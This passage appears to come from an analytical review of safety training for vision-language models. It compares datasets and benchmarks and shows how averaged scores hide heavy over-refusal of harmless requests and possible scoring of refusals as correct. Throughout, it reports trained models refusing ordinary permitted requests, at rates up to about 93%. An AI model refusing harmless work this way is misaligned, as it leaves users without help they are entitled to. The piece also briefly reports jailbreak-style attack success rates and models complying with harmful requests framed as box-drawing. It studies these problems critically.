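| VLGuard alone | 61.6 | 41.6 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 LLaVA examples | 62.8 | 80.8 |
| VLGuard and 5,000 text-only examples | 61.5 | 81.1 |

After training on VLGuard alone, the model refused more than half of the harmless questions, while its average score on ScienceQA and VizWiz rose slightly. Zong and colleagues write that this training "does not compromise helpfulness", which is true only if helpfulness means that average. They recognised the over-refusal and recommended adding ordinary examples to the training data to prevent it. With those examples, LLaVA answered more of the harmless questions than Vicuna, which answered only 74%.

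### Four training sets on two reasoning models

Yousaf and colleagues tested VLGuard on newer models that reason in writing about an image before they answer, LLaVA-CoT and R1-OneVision. They compared it with three other training sets, using the same LoRA settings for each:

- Think-in-Safety, from 2025, has about 4,000 examples with reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.
- *MSR-Align* (Xia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has reasoning that refers to details in the image and cites a written safety rule.
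- SGSA, the team's own method, takes the requests from Think-in-Safety but has the model being trained write the responses.

For a harmful request, SGSA first has the model reason about the request with a short safety warning in the prompt. The model then rewrites this reasoning to explain why the request is harmful, and writes a refusal based on the new reasoning. It answers harmless requests as usual.

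Here are the scores on ordinary tasks. TextVQA tests reading text in images, and VQAv2 asks general questions about photos.

| Model | Test | Original | VLGuard | Think-in-Safety | MSR-Align | SGSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | ScienceQA | 86.8 | 69.6 | 85.2 | 73.2 | 89.6 |
| LLaVA-CoT | MathVista | 42.4 | 38.4 | 37.6 | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| LLaVA-CoT | TextVQA | 62.8 | 64.8 | 61.6 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
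| LLaVA-CoT | VizWiz | 42.4 | 62.4 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaVA-CoT | VQAv2 | 73.2 | 66.4 | 61.6 | 55.6 | 70.4 |
| LLaVA-CoT | Average | 61.5 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| R1-OneVision | ScienceQA | 83.2 | 80.8 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| R1-OneVision | MathVista | 52.0 | 53.6 | 44.8 | 53.2 | 50.8 |
| R1-OneVision | TextVQA | 64.0 | 65.6 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 66.4 |
| R1-OneVision | VizWiz | 43.6 | 62.4 | 53.6 | 54.4 | 43.6 |
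| R1-OneVision | VQAv2 | 72.8 | 67.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 68.4 |
| R1-OneVision | Average | 63.1 | 66.0 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 62.6 |

The next table shows over-refusal rates for the same models on two sets of harmless requests, MMSafetyAware and MOSSBench. The last column is the average success rate of two kinds of attack that try to get harmful answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training data | MMSafetyAware | MOSSBench | Average over-refusal | Successful attacks |
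|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, original | 45.1 | 16.3 | 30.7 | 58.1 |
| VLGuard | 99.8 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 0.5 |
| Think-in-Safety | 82.0 | 61.3 | 71.7 | 2.8 |
| MSR-Align | 73.9 | 45.3 | 59.6 | 11.7 |
| SGSA | 57.5 | 54.3 | 55.9 | 1.7 |
| R1-OneVision, original | 63.5 | 3.3 | 33.4 | 60.3 |
| VLGuard | 93.5 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 0.2 |
| Think-in-Safety | 82.9 | 56.0 | 69.5 | 1.3 |
| MSR-Align | 80.6 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 6.1 |
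| SGSA | 69.2 | 48.3 | 58.7 | 2.6 |

On LLaVA-CoT, VLGuard lowered the average score on ordinary tasks by only 1.2 points but raised over-refusal from 30.7% to 93.2%. (The paper's text gives 97.4%, which doesn't match the average of the two tests.) On R1-OneVision, it raised the average score by 2.9 points and over-refusal from 33.4% to 85.2%. A developer who looked only at the first table would have considered VLGuard the best training set for that model.

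The two over-refusal tests measure different things. In MMSafetyAware, the researchers show the model an image and a sentence and ask whether the sentence is safe, yes or no. In one example, the image shows people playing basketball and the sentence is "Shoot!!" The model trained on Think-in-Safety reasons that the word could be ambiguous and declines to help. That is a poor judgment, but the model's only task was to classify the sentence. MOSSBench contains actual requests, so its results are probably closer to what a user would experience.

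Compared with Think-in-Safety, SGSA reduced LLaVA-CoT's over-refusal by 24.5 points on MMSafetyAware but by only 7 points on MOSSBench. The model still refused more than half of MOSSBench's harmless requests, versus 16.3% before any safety training. SGSA's safety gains also varied between tests. On BeaverTails-V, another set of harmful requests, the model gave harmful responses 30.0% of the time, down from 61.8%.

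VLGuard's very high over-refusal may partly reflect how Yousaf and colleagues used it. They don't say whether they added the 5,000 ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues recommend. VLGuard caused severe over-refusal in 2024 when it was used without those examples.

### What the average hides

Every score in the table of ordinary tasks is a multiple of 0.4, which suggests 250 questions per test, although Yousaf and colleagues don't give the number. A score on 250 questions has a standard error of up to 3.2 points, so many of the smaller differences could be noise. The table below applies McNemar's test to VLGuard's effect on LLaVA-CoT. The paper doesn't report how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the last column shows what those numbers would have to be for a significant result.

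| Test | Change in points | Change in questions | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | −17.2 | −43 | yes, however many answers changed |
| MathVista | −4.0 | −10 | only if 20 answers or fewer changed |
| TextVQA | +2.0 | +5 | no |
| VizWiz | +20.0 | +50 | yes, however many answers changed |
| VQAv2 | −6.8 | −17 | only if about 65 answers or fewer changed |

The average hardly moved because the model lost a net 70 correct answers on three tests and gained 55 on the other two. MSR-Align's losses on ScienceQA and VQAv2 and Think-in-Safety's loss on VQAv2 are also statistically significant, regardless of how many individual answers changed. SGSA's average rose by 0.6 points, which is eight questions out of 1,250, so it is not evidence that the method makes a model more capable. These calculations don't cover variation between training runs.

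VizWiz has a large influence on the averages. Here is the change in average score with and without it:

| Training data | LLaVA-CoT, five tests | LLaVA-CoT, without VizWiz | R1-OneVision, five tests | R1-OneVision, without VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | −1.2 | −6.5 | +2.9 | −1.1 |
| Think-in-Safety | −0.4 | −4.8 | −4.9 | −8.6 |
| MSR-Align | −3.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| SGSA | +0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

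Without VizWiz, every training set lowered the average on both models.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems unlikely to make it 20 points better at describing photos for blind people. The VizWiz score may have risen because refusals sometimes count as correct. Blind people can't check whether a photo is sharp or shows the right object, so some questions about their photos probably have no answer. In this study, GPT-4o compared each response with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect. If the reference answer is that the question is unanswerable, GPT-4o might mark "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as correct.

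The results fit this explanation fairly well. On LLaVA-CoT, the four training sets rank in the same order for VizWiz scores as for over-refusal, with VLGuard first, then Think-in-Safety, MSR-Align and SGSA. On R1-OneVision, the order is the same except that Think-in-Safety and MSR-Align swap places on VizWiz, where their scores differ by two questions. With only four training sets, this could be a coincidence. Safety training might instead make answers shorter and easier to match with the reference. Some small gains have another cause, because Zong and colleagues' LLaVA-1.5-7B gained 1.1 points on VizWiz when they only removed unsafe examples from its training data.

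Reading the 50 or more newly correct VizWiz answers would settle the question. If most are refusals, the gain comes from a flaw in the scoring. Reading the ScienceQA answers would likewise show whether VLGuard made the model worse at science or made it refuse science questions. The published scores don't distinguish between the two.

### Other training methods

Xia and colleagues tested MSR-Align themselves before Yousaf's team did. They trained three small models on it and, for comparison, on two existing safety datasets, SPA-VL and BeaverTails-V. These are the total scores on MM-Vet:

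| Model | Original | SPA-VL | BeaverTails-V | MSR-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL | 29.3 | 28.1 | 28.0 | 28.9 |
| InternVL2.5-1B-MPO | 32.1 | 19.5 | 27.4 | 30.0 |
| VLM-R1 | 38.6 | 35.8 | 28.0 | 36.1 |

With MSR-Align, the total score fell by 0.4 to 2.5 points on all three models, although Xia and colleagues' abstract describes it as "preserving or enhancing general reasoning performance". Some partial scores rose, such as R1-VL's score for reading text, which went from 28.6 to 32.7. The test has 218 questions, so the losses in the total come to between one and five or six full marks, and each could be noise. VLM-R1's figure for BeaverTails-V is doubtful because the total and all six partial scores are identical to R1-VL's, probably through a copying error.

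Xia and colleagues' conclusion about refusals is more questionable. They discuss the risk that safety training teaches models to refuse indiscriminately, and cite their MM-Vet results as evidence that MSR-Align avoids it. But few MM-Vet questions look dangerous enough to provoke a refusal. In Yousaf and colleagues' experiment, MSR-Align raised the refusal rate on MOSSBench from 16.3% to 45.3% for LLaVA-CoT and from 3.3% to 43.3% for R1-OneVision. The two teams trained different models with different settings, so the rates for Xia and colleagues' models may differ.

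Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HoliSafe*, combined safety training with a small classifier inside the model. This two-layer network identifies the type of harm an image may show, such as drug crime or self-injury. They trained it with the rest of the model on about 10,000 safety examples and 10,000 ordinary ones. The LLaVA-based version is called SafeLLaVA. Each cell below gives the original model's score, then the safer version's. The average also includes POPE and MMStar, a general test of vision-language models.

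| Original model | MMMU | VizWiz | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.3, 34.6 | 54.4, 55.6 | 52.3, 52.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 34.8, 34.2 | 56.7, 57.6 | 53.4, 53.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4, 43.8 | 50.7, 50.4 | 57.3, 56.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.6, 47.7 | 44.4, 47.1 | 58.7, 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.1, 50.4 | 70.6, 70.5 | 67.9, 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 57.9, 59.7 | 64.8, 62.1 | 68.6, 68.5 |

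SafeLLaVA-7B lost 0.7 points on MMMU, or about six of the 900 validation questions, which could easily be noise. The larger Gemma model lost 4.9 points, or about 44 questions, which would be statistically significant unless about half its answers had switched between right and wrong. Its average score fell by only 1.1 points, partly because its VizWiz score again rose.

Lee, Kim and colleagues also measured how often SafeLLaVA-7B refuses harmless requests. When they trained the model without ordinary examples, it refused 1.0% of harmless requests, and 10.4% of attacks succeeded. Adding 10,000 ordinary examples lowered the refusal rate to 0.3% but raised the attack success rate to 15.4%. With 15,000, refusals fell to 0.1% and successful attacks rose to 19.2%. These refusal rates are very low, but they come from requests in which neither the image nor the text is unsafe, and harmless photos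 that look alarming would be a harder test.

Showing a model the same request with different images teaches the distinction more directly. In *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a request for help planning an event may be harmless by itself but unsafe with a photo of a riot. The team used an image editor to make 10,115 pairs in which one image makes the request safe and the other makes it unsafe. They then trained the model to prefer a response with its matching image over the same response with the other image.

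On Qwen2-VL-7B, this training raised the average safety score from 71.5% to 96.9%. The trained model refused 6.3% of harmless requests on average across MOSSBench and VLSU, a benchmark that combines images and text whose joint meaning may be unsafe. This over-refusal rate rose from 4.1% after 1,000 training examples to 8.9% after 20,000, then fell to 6.3% after the full 53,101, while safety generally improved.

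Wu and colleagues used three general tests, MMStar, RealWorldQA and MathVision (a set of maths problems with images). Training on their dataset changed the average score by −1.0, +0.8 and −0.6 points on three models. The four other safety datasets gave lower averages on two of the models, but three of the four gave slightly higher averages on Qwen2-VL-7B. On Qwen3-VL-8B, most of the loss was in maths. The dataset MM-RLHF lowered that model's MathVision score from 55.2 to 44.5 but raised its RealWorldQA score slightly, so the average fell by only 4.0 points. Half of the loss in maths came from a first round of training that all the compared versions shared. Safety training can therefore damage a skill such as maths even when the score on a general test of photos doesn't fall.

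### Checks at answer time

A method that acts only on suspicious requests can leave most answers alone, as CopyGuard does. Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, proposed an early method of this kind for harmful images. It uses two checks and intervenes only if

image score ≥ image threshold, and answer score ≤ answer threshold

The image score comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. CLIP compares the user's image with a list of unsafe subjects, and a close match gives a high score. Meanwhile, the vision-language model writes a draft answer. A separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, rates the draft for safety and usefulness. If either check finds no problem, the user gets the draft.

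If both checks find a problem, the model starts again with a fixed opening such as "As an AI assistant," which makes a refusal more likely. With the opening alone, the model often began with a refusal, continued with "However" and then gave the harmful information. ETA therefore also generates several candidates for each sentence, scores them and keeps the best one.

Requiring both checks to fail protects harmless requests about alarming pictures. If a nurse uploads a photo of a wound and asks how to clean it, CLIP may flag the photo, but the reward model should accept an ordinary answer about first aid. Ding and colleagues found that this rule balanced safety and usefulness better than the other combinations they tried. The image check separated safe from unsafe images well in a trial with 100 of each, but the safe images were everyday photos from COCO. It would probably separate them less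 well if the safe images also showed weapons or injuries, and the reward model would then have to prevent most of the false alarms.

ETA reduced unsafe responses to one type of attack by 87.5%. GPT-4 judged its answers at least as helpful as the comparison method's in 96.6% of cases. On a benchmark of charts or exam problems, the trigger rate limits how much the score can fall, as it does for CopyGuard. ETA saves less time than CopyGuard, though, because it has to wait for the draft before rating it.

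Changing the prompt is simpler than adding checks, but it tends to reduce either over-refusal or unsafe answers while increasing the other. *VLSU* (Palaskar et al., 2026) tested different instructions for Gemini-1.5. One change reduced refusals of borderline requests that deserved an answer from 62.4% to 10.4%, but also reduced refusals of unsafe requests from 90.8% to 53.9%.

A safety test can include safe requests so that a model cannot score well by refusing everything. *SafeRI* (2026), which intervenes on single tokens as the model writes, tests general ability on MM-Vet and safety on MSSBench, whose 1,960 pairs of requests and images are half safe and half unsafe. *VSCBench* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,600 pairs to test whether a model answers unsafe requests and whether it refuses safe ones.

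### MOSSBench and a milder case of over-refusal

MOSSBench divides its harmless requests by what makes them look suspicious. Some images exaggerate a risk. Others show something harmful together with a sign that forbids it, and others are easy to misinterpret. Yousaf and colleagues report these refusal rates for LLaVA-CoT, in percent:

| Type of harmless request | Original | Think-in-Safety | SGSA |
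|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated risk | 7.0 | 66.0 | 48.0 |
| Harm that the image forbids | 17.0 | 62.0 | 71.8 |
| Easily misinterpreted | 25.0 | 56.0 | 43.0 |

SGSA did better than Think-in-Safety on two types of MOSSBench query but worse on those where the image forbids the harm. The researchers suggest that the model overlooks the prohibition sign and reacts only to the harmful object. An overall score would hide this weakness.

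Over-refusal can be much milder. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer by marking a place in an image with a point or a box. A robot might use such a box to decide what to pick up. The study found that a model may refuse a harmful question in words but comply when the same question asks for a box. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B refused to say which object would roll off a conveyor belt and injure somebody, but it drew the box.

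Adding one safety instruction to the prompt raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of harmful requests for a bounding box from 9.7% to 39.5% on VLSU. But it also raised the model's refusals of harmless questions that called for a written answer from 0% to 43.7%.

Shayegani and colleagues had more success with training. Their training data combined refusals, 1,548 ordinary examples of marking objects, and harmless requests that the model had answered correctly before training. These are the results for two models, in percent. PointArena tests how well a model marks the right place in ordinary tasks.

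| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | VisionReasoner-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests for a box or point (VLSU) | 9.7 → 96.5 | 3.9 → 97.4 |
| PointArena | 65.5 → 65.4 | 62.4 → 64.1 |
| Refusals of harmless requests similar to the training data (VLSU, written answers) | 0.0 → 2.0 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (MOSSBench) | 15.3 → 24.7 | 2.3 → 13.0 |

Qwen3-VL-8B's score on PointArena changed by about one question out of 982, but its refusals on MOSSBench rose by 9.4 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with 300 requests, which would mean 28 more refusals, too many to be plausibly explained by chance changes in individual answers. The increase is small compared with those Shayegani and colleagues quote from Rong and colleagues (2026) for a reasoning version of the same model, which refused 21.0% of MOSSBench requests before safety training, 64.0% after Think-in-Safety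 and 95.0% after VLGuard. Yousaf and colleagues report similar results, so the severe over-refusal isn't limited to one team's models.

Testing only on VLSU's harmless requests would have understated over-refusal, since refusals rose by just 2.0 points there. Those requests resemble examples the model was trained on, whereas MOSSBench was new to it. A developer who tests for over-refusal with examples held out from the training data may therefore miss most of it.

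The team also trained Qwen3-VL-8B without the safety examples that call for a written answer. This version scored 68.2% on PointArena, higher than both the original and the fully trained model, and refused 55.0% of the harmless requests on MOSSBench.
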